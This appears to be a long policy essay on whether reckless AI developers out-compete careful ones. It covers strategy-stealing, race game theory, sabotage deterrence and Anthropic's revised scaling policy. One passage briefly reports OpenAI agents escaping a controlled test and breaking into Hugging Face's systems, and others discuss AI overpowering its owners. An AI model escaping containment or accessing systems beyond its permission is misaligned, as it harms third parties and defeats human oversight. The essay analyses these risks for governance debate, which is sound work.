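| What could go wrong | Who would gain | How much it worries Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| People can build smart AI but cannot choose its aims | Anyone who happens to want what the AI wants | The most important failure |
| Values change from one generation to the next | Later generations | Common in history, but a minor worry |
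| Institutions pursue their own ends | Goals that are easy to measure | A real problem, but smaller than AI alignment |
| People must stay alive to decide what they want | A side that can threaten them with a plague | Manageable, at worst by putting people in cold storage |
| Someone manipulates the people an AI serves | The manipulator | Potentially a huge liability |
| Some values are easier to argue for | Simple ideologies | Worse than the two above, because it matters before AI is powerful |
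| A minority makes threats when bargaining | The side more willing to destroy things | Unsure, but possibly a big deal |
| Some actors do not mind risking the world | Reckless actors | Probably not a big deal |
| Some goals are easier to unite around | Actors with simple, explicit goals | Probably not a big problem |
| Civilisations like ours exist inside simulations | Unclear | Rarely thinks about it |
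| People want things besides long-run influence | Actors that want only influence | Probably a one-time loss |

Christiano gives only a few lines to recklessness, the item closest to Leong's claim. He accepts that actors who do not care whether the world is destroyed can use productive but risky strategies that cautious actors cannot copy. He plays this down because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident. Fewer people are trying to cause it, but he thinks there are enough of them to make deliberate attempts the larger danger. He adds that this depends on technology and that he could easily be wrong.

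This compares two ways everyone might die, so it does little to show that recklessness brings no advantage. Most of the reckless companies in Leong's argument would strongly oppose ending the world, but they could still profit from taking smaller risks, even if terrorists were the greater threat to human survival.

Lukas Finnveden gives a better account of such companies in a comment on the post. He points out that a small group has less reason to pay for public goods, such as a lower chance of extinction, but benefits from them as much as anyone. If a large company spends heavily on preventing disasters and a small one spends nothing, both are equally protected, and the small one has more left for growth. Taylor's theorem does not cover this case because it assumes a prize of fixed size, whereas the large company spends money to protect the whole prize.

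The last failure in the table also matters for companies. If people used only a tenth of their 99 per cent of resources to influence the future, and the AI used all of its 1 per cent, the AI would have about 9 per cent of the influence. Christiano expects this loss to happen only once, and thinks the majority could recover some of it, for instance by taxing savers. He is more concerned that people may have strong preferences about how they acquire resources, because an unscrupulous actor could then keep increasing its share unless the majority agreed to crush it.

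Safety work reduces a careful company's resources in much the same way, except that the loss recurs with every new model.

The threats in the table are harder to copy. If 1 per cent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99 per cent gain little by making the same threat, because they have far more to lose.

Christiano still concludes that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on, provided people also think about how it might fail. He says that in practice a large majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. The 23 readers who entered probabilities in a poll on the post were mostly less convinced. Their median for his conclusion was 28 per cent, and only four went above 50. They were self-selected forum users, but most knew the argument well enough to have an opinion.

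### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai's main objection is that people who keep control of an AI may also keep making their own mistakes. In the discussion with Christiano, he imagines playing chess against a superhuman AI. He can see that it is getting better positions, but this does not help unless he lets an AI of his own, which plays only to win, choose every move. A careful actor that insists on understanding each step before approving it could have the same problem. It would know that its rival was gathering something valuable but would not understand how.

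Christiano replies that Dai has the wrong instructions in mind. He thinks people should tell their AI to acquire influence that they can use later, and to make sure they stay in control of it, rather than to start a car company because car companies are profitable. The AI could then use everything an unaligned AI would know about which resources are worth having. A good AI would go after those resources if the user would agree that they were more useful.

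That answers the chess example only if the AI already does what its user would want on reflection. Dai argued that this requires the AI to learn how a particular person would reflect, and doubted that anyone had shown this to be easy. Christiano agreed that the main way the plan could fail was that the AI might not try to do the right thing. He said he did not have time to continue the discussion, and several of Dai's questions remained open.

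Christiano and Dai also discussed people who misjudge their own interests. Christiano had treated a lack of interest in the distant future as a one-time handicap. Dai replied that people might care much more about the distant future if they thought it through, so even one loss could deprive them of much of what they would have wanted. Christiano said that he worried about this too, and suggested adding to his list that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI "that seemed like a good idea at the time", which would increase its share even though nobody wanted it to win. These people would be unwise in Leong's sense, and they would lose their resources to the AI.

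Dai also questioned whether important decisions can always wait. Some bargains may depend on what each side committed to before thinking through what the other would do, so an actor that keeps calculating while it gathers resources may miss the chance to commit. Finnveden replied that only some kinds of thinking would cause this problem. Studying how other civilisations bargain might do harm, for example, but working out how to cool computers better should not. These arguments are very speculative, but the problem also has more ordinary versions, such as a company that puts off deciding what it thinks of a proposed law and is still undecided when the vote takes place.

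### When agreement cannot help

In a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete with other values, and separated two problems that he thinks people often confuse. In one, competition leaves everyone worse off than they could have been, as when two countries build huge arsenals because each fears the other. Both would prefer to have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Neither wants the race for its own sake, so an agreement that both could rely on would solve the problem, though they may find it hard to trust each other.

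The other problem arises when having good values is itself a disadvantage. Carlsmith's main example is an actor that wants only to grow and consume, which he compares to a locust. If it competed for galaxies with an AI that wants to make as many paper clips as possible, the locust might burn all of each new galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. The paper-clip maker would want to save that material and would willingly sign an agreement not to burn galaxies, but the locust would have no reason to sign, because burning galaxies is what it wants to do.

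Wei Dai had made a related point in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, arguing that settling space is closer to a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource by each taking too much. Taylor's proof requires a fixed total, but the total changes if actors can burn more resources to grab a larger share. Another commenter replied that such waste was possible but unlikely, because the parties would probably find it easy to negotiate. Dai answered that even if they did, this would not restore the fixed total on which strategy-stealing depends.

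Carlsmith mentions several more ordinary disadvantages for good actors. A good actor may refuse to lie, cheat or steal even when its rival is willing to. The most competitive strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, in which case copying it would defeat the purpose of winning. Good actors may also have to protect fragile humans and spend resources making sure their successors share their values, while other actors do not care what their successors want.

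He also suggests that less reflective or cautious agents may gain even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. An actor might adopt a strategy that causes great suffering because it never considered the consequences, although they would have appalled it. This closely resembles Leong's claim about unwise actors. A company that never asks whether its product is addictive can start selling it sooner than one that spends a year finding out, and it can keep the money even if its managers later regret the decision.

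One comment under the talk gives a more extreme example, a race to launch space probes. If the first probes to arrive can claim whatever they reach, people who reflect before launching may find the territory already taken. A hurried launch would also make it harder to put safeguards in place everywhere. Gathering resources first and reflecting later does not help much, because it may be impossible to recall the probes by then.

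Only part of this applies to AI companies. They all employ people, serve people and depend on people staying alive, so human fragility gives reckless companies no obvious advantage over careful ones. Companies do differ in their moral limits and in how long they spend on reflection. When an audience member pressed him, Carlsmith admitted that he could make the assumption fail by choosing whichever rival had the advantage. A real rival may also have scruples and weaknesses. Another questioner pointed out that markets reward companies for giving people what they want. Carlsmith partly agreed but noted that markets weight people's wishes by how much money they have.

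Carlsmith thinks that where good values are inherently at a disadvantage, somebody may have to limit the competition, for example by forbidding anyone to create locust-like agents. This also frightens him, because an authority strong enough to enforce such limits could become totalitarian or stop people from learning and experimenting.

### When gathering resources is the dangerous part

The reply works best for resources that an actor can gather safely and give up later. A careful AI company can raise money, hire engineers and sell a model it has already tested while its board is still debating the company's long-term purpose. If the board decides that the company is growing too fast, it can return money to investors or rent its chips to somebody else. It may lose money on the chips, which become outdated, but little else. Leong's argument is weak here, because a company can gather these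 resources before it has a theory of the good future.

Even safe resources can become harder to redirect over time. Investors expect returns, and engineers who joined to build the best model may leave if the company stops trying. Christiano's worry about institutions also applies, since a company that has spent ten years maximising revenue may find it hard to start maximising anything else.

This view fails when an actor has to take the risk to get the resource. Suppose the most valuable resource is an AI system far more capable than any before it, and nobody yet knows how to control such a system. A careful company cannot train it now and decide later whether that was wise, because the training might already have caused a disaster. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that developing AI quickly is not clearly good even for a selfish actor. A company that builds such a system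 first but cannot control it may not gain any power from it.

Copying also multiplies this sort of risk. Suppose that one of the 100 equal groups trains a dangerous system with a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody. If the other 99 do the same and the risks are independent, they would keep their 99 per cent share, as Taylor's theorem implies, but the chance that everybody survives would fall to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If they all refused, the risk would stay at 1 per cent, but the group that went ahead would probably gain a powerful system that the others lacked. The 99 would do better to stop that group, as Christiano suggests a majority can, or to reach an agreement with it.

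A careful company can therefore decide later what to use its resources for, but it has to know whether a system is safe enough to train before training it.

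## The view that racing wins little that lasts

Some writers think that a developer who trains a dangerous system usually gains little from it, so a careful developer who refuses to train it gives up little. They argue that useful technologies spread to everyone, that a disaster would destroy the winner's gains along with everyone else's, and that rivals would sabotage a leader who was about to get too far ahead to catch.

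### Most technologies spread

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander thinks that earlier technological races did not change the overall balance of power. Thomas Edison perhaps won the race for electricity, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country now has electric power. Karl Benz and Henry Ford made cars early, yet Toyota and Tesla became just as important as their companies. Steve Jobs and Bill Gates did well out of computers, but chip manufacturing is now centred in Taiwan.

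Nuclear weapons are different because they are a "binary technology", which a country either has or lacks. When the United States built atomic bombs, its enemies had nothing comparable, whereas their planes were only slightly worse than its stealth bombers. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, because a country two years behind has somewhat weaker models and can steal the technology to catch up. How well this describes AI depends on how long catching up takes, which researchers can measure.

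Alexander is writing about countries, though, and his examples are less reassuring about companies. He notes that Edison, Benz, Ford, Jobs and Gates all got rich, and that Benz's and Ford's companies are still influential. Leong's claim requires little more than that, because a developer that earns money early can spend it on chips, staff and lobbying, even if every rival has an equally good model three years later. But Alexander's examples are not evidence that recklessness helps, since he does not suggest that Edison or Ford got ahead by skipping precautions.

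Alexander made an exception for recursive self-improvement. If AI improved itself fast enough, China could be six months ahead of the United States one evening and have fusion power and starships the next morning. He doubted that this would happen while computing power limited progress. He also thought it would not help the winner, because nobody could find and fix the faults in a system that went from slightly above human ability to godlike powers overnight. Winning the race therefore brings little advantage if AI is an ordinary technology, and is probably fatal if AI improves explosively.

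This leaves out intermediate speeds. If self-improvement took a year, a six-month lead might be decisive, and the leader would still have some time to test each generation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that most projections put the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years. The exception has also become harder to set aside since Alexander wrote, before GPT-5 was released. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that AI agents' large role in AI engineering today is arguably an early stage of a self-improvement feedback loop.

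### Decisive advantage, real or imagined

A key question for Rendall and colleagues is whether a lead could become decisive, and they do not claim to know the answer. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would leave the rival unable to threaten nuclear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. Rendall and colleagues suspect that people may be as poorly placed to settle this question as gorillas would be to work out how humans could defeat them.

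They are more confident that fear of a decisive advantage can do harm even if no such advantage exists. A government that wrongly expects a disarming first strike may be quick to attack in a crisis, and worry about a rival's breakthrough can lead responsible developers to cut corners. They think China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public, but may feel forced to start if Americans keep insisting there is a race. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the technology industry does much of the lobbying along these lines. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also treats the decision to race as depending on what governments believe about the downsides. An argument that the prize is small therefore prevents a race only if the competitors accept it.

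Between states, this reply explains why a race is dangerous but does not show that anyone gains from it. Two governments can race for an advantage that does not exist, run all the risks and end up with the same gap between them as before. Among companies, the belief that the first developer will win everything can also supply some of the resources, because investors who hold it will pay more for a share of whichever company is ahead. That company can spend their money whether or not they are right.

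### A disaster that includes the winner

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, shows how much the incentive to race depends on the danger. In her games, two players each own ten units and choose whether to build a weapon or an AI system, which costs one unit. If only one of them builds and everybody survives, the builder takes everything the other has. A player's payoffs are:

| | Neither builds | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build |
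|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Building always destroys everything | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Building destroys everything half the time | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the ordinary arms race, building is better whatever the rival does. If building always destroys everything, it is never worth doing. If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, each player wants to do whatever the other does. The same rules imply that building is better when the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent if the rival holds back, and below 90 per cent if the rival builds. Grace says that she made the numbers up and that extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of research, so realistic thresholds are probably much lower.

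Grace also gives an example in which safety work is the better choice, though racing looks sensible. Unaligned AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre outcome. The rival puts everything into capability, and is somewhat more likely than you to waste a success. If you put everything into safety, your chance of being first falls from 50 per cent to zero, but the rival benefits from half of your safety work. In her model, getting the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than an even chance of winning.

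The careful player in that example is certain to lose the race. Grace shows that it should accept losing, which is good advice but gives no reason to doubt Leong, because the reckless player still ends up with the AI.

Grace argues that if dangerous AI is bad for whoever builds it, people would need only good information, not a treaty, to avoid it, just as they avoid eating sand. Good information should deter an unwise developer but may not deter a reckless one. Grace allows for this when she notes that building could still be good for the people deciding, for example because "the costs won't arrive for a while". Suppose a company makes $5 billion a year from increasingly capable models and runs a 3 per cent risk each year of a disaster that kills everyone. It has a 74 per cent chance of reaching the end of the tenth year (0.97¹⁰), and by then it would have made $50 billion that a more careful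 rival had not. A disaster in the eleventh year would not undo the influence the company had already bought.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. These are that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Without both, a state would have no pressing reason to race. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is disastrous if both assumptions are true, though they do not defend either one.

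A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in AI ability. If AI improved gradually, other states would keep up by running their own projects, or would see the result coming and intervene. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or the losing state could still threaten to destroy the winner's cities. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these requirements.

The earliest threat to the leader is war. A nuclear power that expects its deterrent to become worthless has reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories beforehand, in the hope of keeping the conflict limited. Rivals that did not understand what superintelligence meant would have no such reason, but they would not be racing either, so the leader would not need to race. The leader could try to hide the project, but the construction and energy use would be hard to conceal. Rivals might also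 hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Preventing espionage would stop rivals from keeping pace by stealing the leader's work, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

A leader that avoids war may still lose control of its AI. A system able to overpower the world's strongest armies could also overpower its owner, and if its abilities leap suddenly, there is little time to develop ways to control it.

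Even a system that stays under control would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. A coup would become much easier, so a democracy that raced to protect itself from a dictatorship could become one itself. Alexander is less worried about this because he thinks a successful superintelligence would create so much wealth that any ruler who was not a sadist could let everyone live well. But people would have to place a lot of trust in a ruler they could not remove.

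The atomic bomb is a partial precedent. For four years, the United States was the only country that had it. But *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two.

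Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the chance that the other state holds back, restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. They therefore think that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement.

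This argument depends almost entirely on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. A government that valued it at 12 would race whatever it expected its rival to do, and the dilemma would become an ordinary arms race. Katzke and Futerman argue that war, loss of control and dictatorship keep the value low, but a leader who discounts those dangers will not accept the low figure.

They also give an example in which a state builds the system even though it believes the system is dangerous. The United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds the system, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States stops. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it goes ahead. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building the system to below 10 per cent would change its decision, but the shared danger alone does not.

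*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* can be used to estimate how bad a shared disaster must be to deter racing. In its model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster, and a disaster is C times as bad as a safe win is good. The estimates here assume two evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all prize, fairly predictable progress (σ = 0.1) and a risk that depends only on the winner's precautions. A state then does better to pause once C is above about 1.6 if its rival is pausing, or about 9 if its rival is racing. If the loser still gets 30 per cent of the benefit, the 1.6 threshold falls to about 0.8, so the more a technology spreads, the more easily a shared danger deters racing.

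In a range of cases, the same model produces a result quite close to Leong's claim. The leading state fears a disaster and is likely to win anyway, so it pauses. The state behind it is less worried, sees a small chance to overtake, and races.

Most of this argument doesn't apply to a company that sells coding assistants, because Katzke and Futerman are writing about state projects to build superintelligence, which they distinguish from keeping a general lead in technology. A reckless developer could earn money from ordinary products for years before anyone had a reason to bomb its data centres.

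### Sabotage of whoever is ahead

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if losing to a rival seems worse than risking everyone's life. They compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". To restrain the race, they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to disable any rival project that seems about to give its owner complete dominance.

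The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. States would begin with spying and covert sabotage, escalate to overt cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible because the data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The clearest trigger would be a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human involvement.

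Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that ignores it loses, at worst, roughly what it would lose by giving in, which is its programme. Suppose a government values superintelligence at $10 trillion, would have to spend another $200 billion to build it, and sees a 10 per cent chance of escaping sabotage. Carrying on is worth $800 billion on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the government carries on.

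Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even then. The government has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it may choose safer methods if rivals attack only the most dangerous ones. Other states can also escalate step by step until the government would lose more by defying them than it would gain from the programme. This is a fair answer to the arithmetic, but protection creates another problem. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, although they think visible signs of an intelligence explosion could change this.

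The threat also requires enough warning. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes in *Refining MAIM* that deterrence assumes a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. He worries that self-improvement could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years, which would leave plenty of time to intervene.

Sabotage penalises a developer for being ahead, and only partly for being reckless. A careful state that led the field would also look threatening to its rivals, which could not rely on its promise to use superintelligence peacefully. If attackers targeted only projects in which AI designs its own successors, they would mostly hit developers taking large risks. But frightened governments with poor intelligence about their rivals may attack careful developers too.

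The argument from sabotage also conflicts with the argument that technology spreads. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025) doubt that either superpower could gain a decisive lead, since China and the United States are probably only months apart. If they are right, there is little reason for sabotage. But Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a leader could leave everyone else behind, in which case Alexander's comparison with the stealth bomber fails.

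Of the three arguments, only Alexander's disputes the advantage itself. It holds that the lead won't last, though the leader can still get rich in the meantime. The arguments from shared disaster and from sabotage both assume that the winner would gain something enormous if it survived and its rivals left it alone. They are reasons not to want that gain, and they are most persuasive to actors that expect to bear the loss themselves. A developer that expects to cash out before the disaster, or a government that would rather risk extinction than come second, can accept both arguments and keep racing.

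## The view that speed is the responsible choice

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously still want careful developers to race. They accept Leong's premise that the leading developers gain money and influence, and conclude that careful developers must not let anyone else lead. Others defend speed because they think the dangers are small or that delay does more harm. If they are right, a company that hurries may not be reckless.

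### Why careful developers might need to lead

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several versions of the case for careful leadership. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that safety researchers need frontier models to work on, because the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. It also argued that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers probably can't prove it without using them.

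Anthropic admitted that it faced a "difficult trade-off", because research meant to improve safety could also speed up dangerous technology. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only when the gap with the best public models had narrowed. It also wrote that if safety proved close to unsolvable, the right response could include halting AI progress, and that people should act as if safety might be that hard until they had enough evidence otherwise.

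This argument supports staying near the frontier but not necessarily leading it, since a company six months behind could still study most of the same problems. The case for being first depends more on influence. One commenter on the LessWrong post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* thinks Anthropic does more good by winning customers, hiring the best people and dealing with governments from a strong position.

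Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said in an interview that he thought pausing the technology was "just not possible". He argued that foreign adversaries would carry on, and that investors with trillions of dollars at stake had opposed him when he proposed even slight restrictions.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic had nevertheless promised to pause under certain conditions, regardless of what its competitors did. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

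Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise, citing a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful ones could no longer study safety or work for the public's benefit. It added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates the precautions Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

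Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in the post announcing the new version: tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. For example, according to a RAND report, security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic had managed the existing level of safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs", so it was mainly worried about later levels.

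An appendix to version 3.0 lists what Anthropic would still do in response to competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can strongly argue that they have contained the risk | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their precautions |
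| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" means roughly that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The three rows include no promise to delay when a close competitor has weak precautions, the situation Leong's argument addresses. Anthropic did add a check for such cases. If the company justifies going ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and the trust that helps oversee it must both approve the risk report. Anthropic (2026) also clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

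The change makes sense if a lone pause would achieve little. But Anthropic's warning about who sets the pace also applies to its own policy. If a careful developer keeps going because a less careful one does, the less careful one sets the pace for both.

### Whether one company's pause would matter

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, returned to the question when discussing recursive self-improvement. Anthropic thought that slowing down would "likely be a good thing" if it were possible, but that everyone might be less safe if a slowdown let "the least cautious actors" catch up. The company expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. One company could pause immediately, but this "accomplishes much less", because it would change who was in front without creating a wider process for deciding what to do.

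This argument depends on how much competition reduces developers' caution. As a rough illustration, suppose a careful developer's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a reckless rival's has a 20 per cent chance. If the careful developer drops out, the rival wins and the risk is 20 per cent. If it stays in and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 15 per cent, provided neither developer becomes less careful. But if the rival responds by taking less care and its risk rises to 35 per cent, the overall risk rises to 22.5 per cent, and the careful developer should have dropped out. Staying in also fails to reduce the risk if the careful developer has to become as risky as the rival to keep up.

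*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that a pause would change what others do. It imagines Anthropic stopping capability work for three months, putting all its resources into safety and letting outsiders verify this. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both said something like "if the others stop, we would stop too", so a pause would put pressure on them. It would also show politicians that the danger was real. Slower competitors could not catch up much in three months.

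Several commenters disagree. One says Anthropic could pause alone only once, with very little chance of starting a global pause. Another thinks a lone pause would work better later, when researchers at more companies are worried. A third points out that Anthropic could cite specific, easily understood dangers when it held back its Mythos model, and that a pause over vaguer worries, followed by a restart without much progress, would send a weaker signal. Nobody has tried a pause like this, so the evidence can't settle the argument. But a three-month pause would probably hurt a leading company much less than giving up the race, and Anthropic's statement that a lone pause would change the front-runner applies best to a long pause.

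### The United States and China

The same argument applies between countries. If the United States slowed down and China did not, China might take the lead and use it in ways that Americans would have prevented. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that powerful AI in the wrong hands "could be the ultimate tool of autocracy". On this view, it matters greatly whether the leading country has courts and elections that can restrain its leaders.

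President Trump reaches a similar conclusion without accepting the danger. The Cyprus Mail reported that in September 2026 he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said any slowdown benefited only China. Chinese state media accused Amodei of using Cold War tactics to preserve an American monopoly.

A politically freer country is not necessarily more careful about accidents, however. The same Cyprus Mail account describes China as proposing state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing for AI, while the US Congress had made little progress on bills to regulate it. Proposals don't prove careful conduct, and a government could test for accidents while using AI to watch its citizens. But someone who wants the United States to lead because it is freer needs separate evidence that it would be more careful. Katzke and Futerman's warning that a race could itself concentrate power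 also weakens the argument that the freer country should lead.

### Telling a sincere case from an excuse

Any developer can claim to be racing for everyone's good. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that each company might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, even if all five are sincere.

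Developers face strong pressure to believe that speed is the responsible choice. In *Anthropic*, a critical note on the company's founding rationale, Matuschak complains that the company never discussed incentives, although its founders, funders and staff would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and then released models that did. This is one critic's account, but it is what one would expect if the company had given in to that pressure.

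A developer that sincerely races for the sake of safety should be willing to give up income for it. There is some evidence that Anthropic is willing. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company limited its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations in April 2026. It also refused to let the US Defense Department remove its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and said that the government's retaliation would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. But the Fudan analysis treats both decisions as part of building a brand, and a reputation for safety can also bring in money. Anthropic also released two new models five days after its June statement. This did not break its word, since it had offered to pause only if others did, but it shows that a conditional offer requires little sacrifice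 from a developer until the condition is met.

How a company uses a lead is more informative. If it wants to be ahead so that it can be careful, it should at some point give up lead time to take more care. Anthropic has promised to do this (see the first row of the table above), but only if there is "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, and Anthropic judges that evidence itself. In a close race, it might never have to act on the promise.

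A promise is also more credible when the company cannot withdraw it. Anthropic could have kept its old pledge by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, and its explanation that it preferred to change the policy openly is reasonable. But it removed the pledge before reaching the capability levels where keeping it was likely to require the greatest sacrifices. An outsider cannot tell from this whether the company had learned that the pledge was unwise or had decided not to make those sacrifices.

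Support for rules that someone else enforces is therefore the best test. In his June essay, Amodei asks for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others. The government could block a model that failed, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. A company that only wanted an excuse to race would have little reason to ask for this, unless it expected the rules to hurt competitors more.

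OpenAI took a similar position in the same month, arguing that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Under such rules, each company could still believe itself the most careful, but the outcome would not depend on that belief. However, a company can also call for government action because it expects none soon.

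### The cost of delay

Slowing AI down also slows whatever good it would do. Amodei makes this argument about medicine. He expects AI to produce many more drug candidates, including some for diseases nobody has treated successfully, but the regulatory process typically takes seven or eight years. He wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments, once the simulations work. For such applications, he worries more that regulators will delay progress than that they will miss dangers, although he takes the opposite view of AI itself.

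People who oppose slowing AI development apply the same argument to AI models. They argue that if a better model would lead to a cure, a company that holds it back for a year lets people die who could have lived, and that this shouldn't be called careful. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

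Suppose that delaying AI by a year would lead to a million deaths. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at around 10 per cent would therefore accept the delay if it removed even a small part of that risk, while someone who puts it at one in a million would refuse even if the delay removed the risk entirely. The deaths caused by delay are a serious argument against pauses that achieve nothing, but otherwise the weight this argument deserves depends on the size of the risk.

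### Whether the fears are overstated

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) points out that three years after earlier warnings, humanity still exists and American unemployment is 4.3 per cent. This is fair evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026, but weak evidence about extinction, because even a 2 per cent annual risk would have left a 94 per cent chance of surviving three years (0.98³).

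The technical objections are stronger. According to Fudan University, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that physical limits and the time real-world processes take would constrain recursive self-improvement. He also thinks that current language models lack the physical and spatial understanding that general intelligence requires. Gary Marcus, another critic of the field, objects that Anthropic's evidence mostly concerns faster programming tools under human supervision, which is very different from AI improving itself. Anthropic agrees that self-improvement has not yet happened and that its figures for lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain.

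If LeCun is right, a sudden and permanent lead is much less likely, and so is losing control of a superintelligence. But a company can be reckless with a system that falls well short of general intelligence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents did this without the physical understanding that LeCun thinks is missing.

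### Whether the market rewards care

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argues that AI companies have reason to work on safety without needing to agree on it. Responding in September 2026 to Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, he wrote that trust and alignment were becoming the capabilities that would set AI products apart, and that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*. He argued that users would avoid agents that ignored their instructions, and that companies would be liable for the harm they caused. He also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to wait, Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*.

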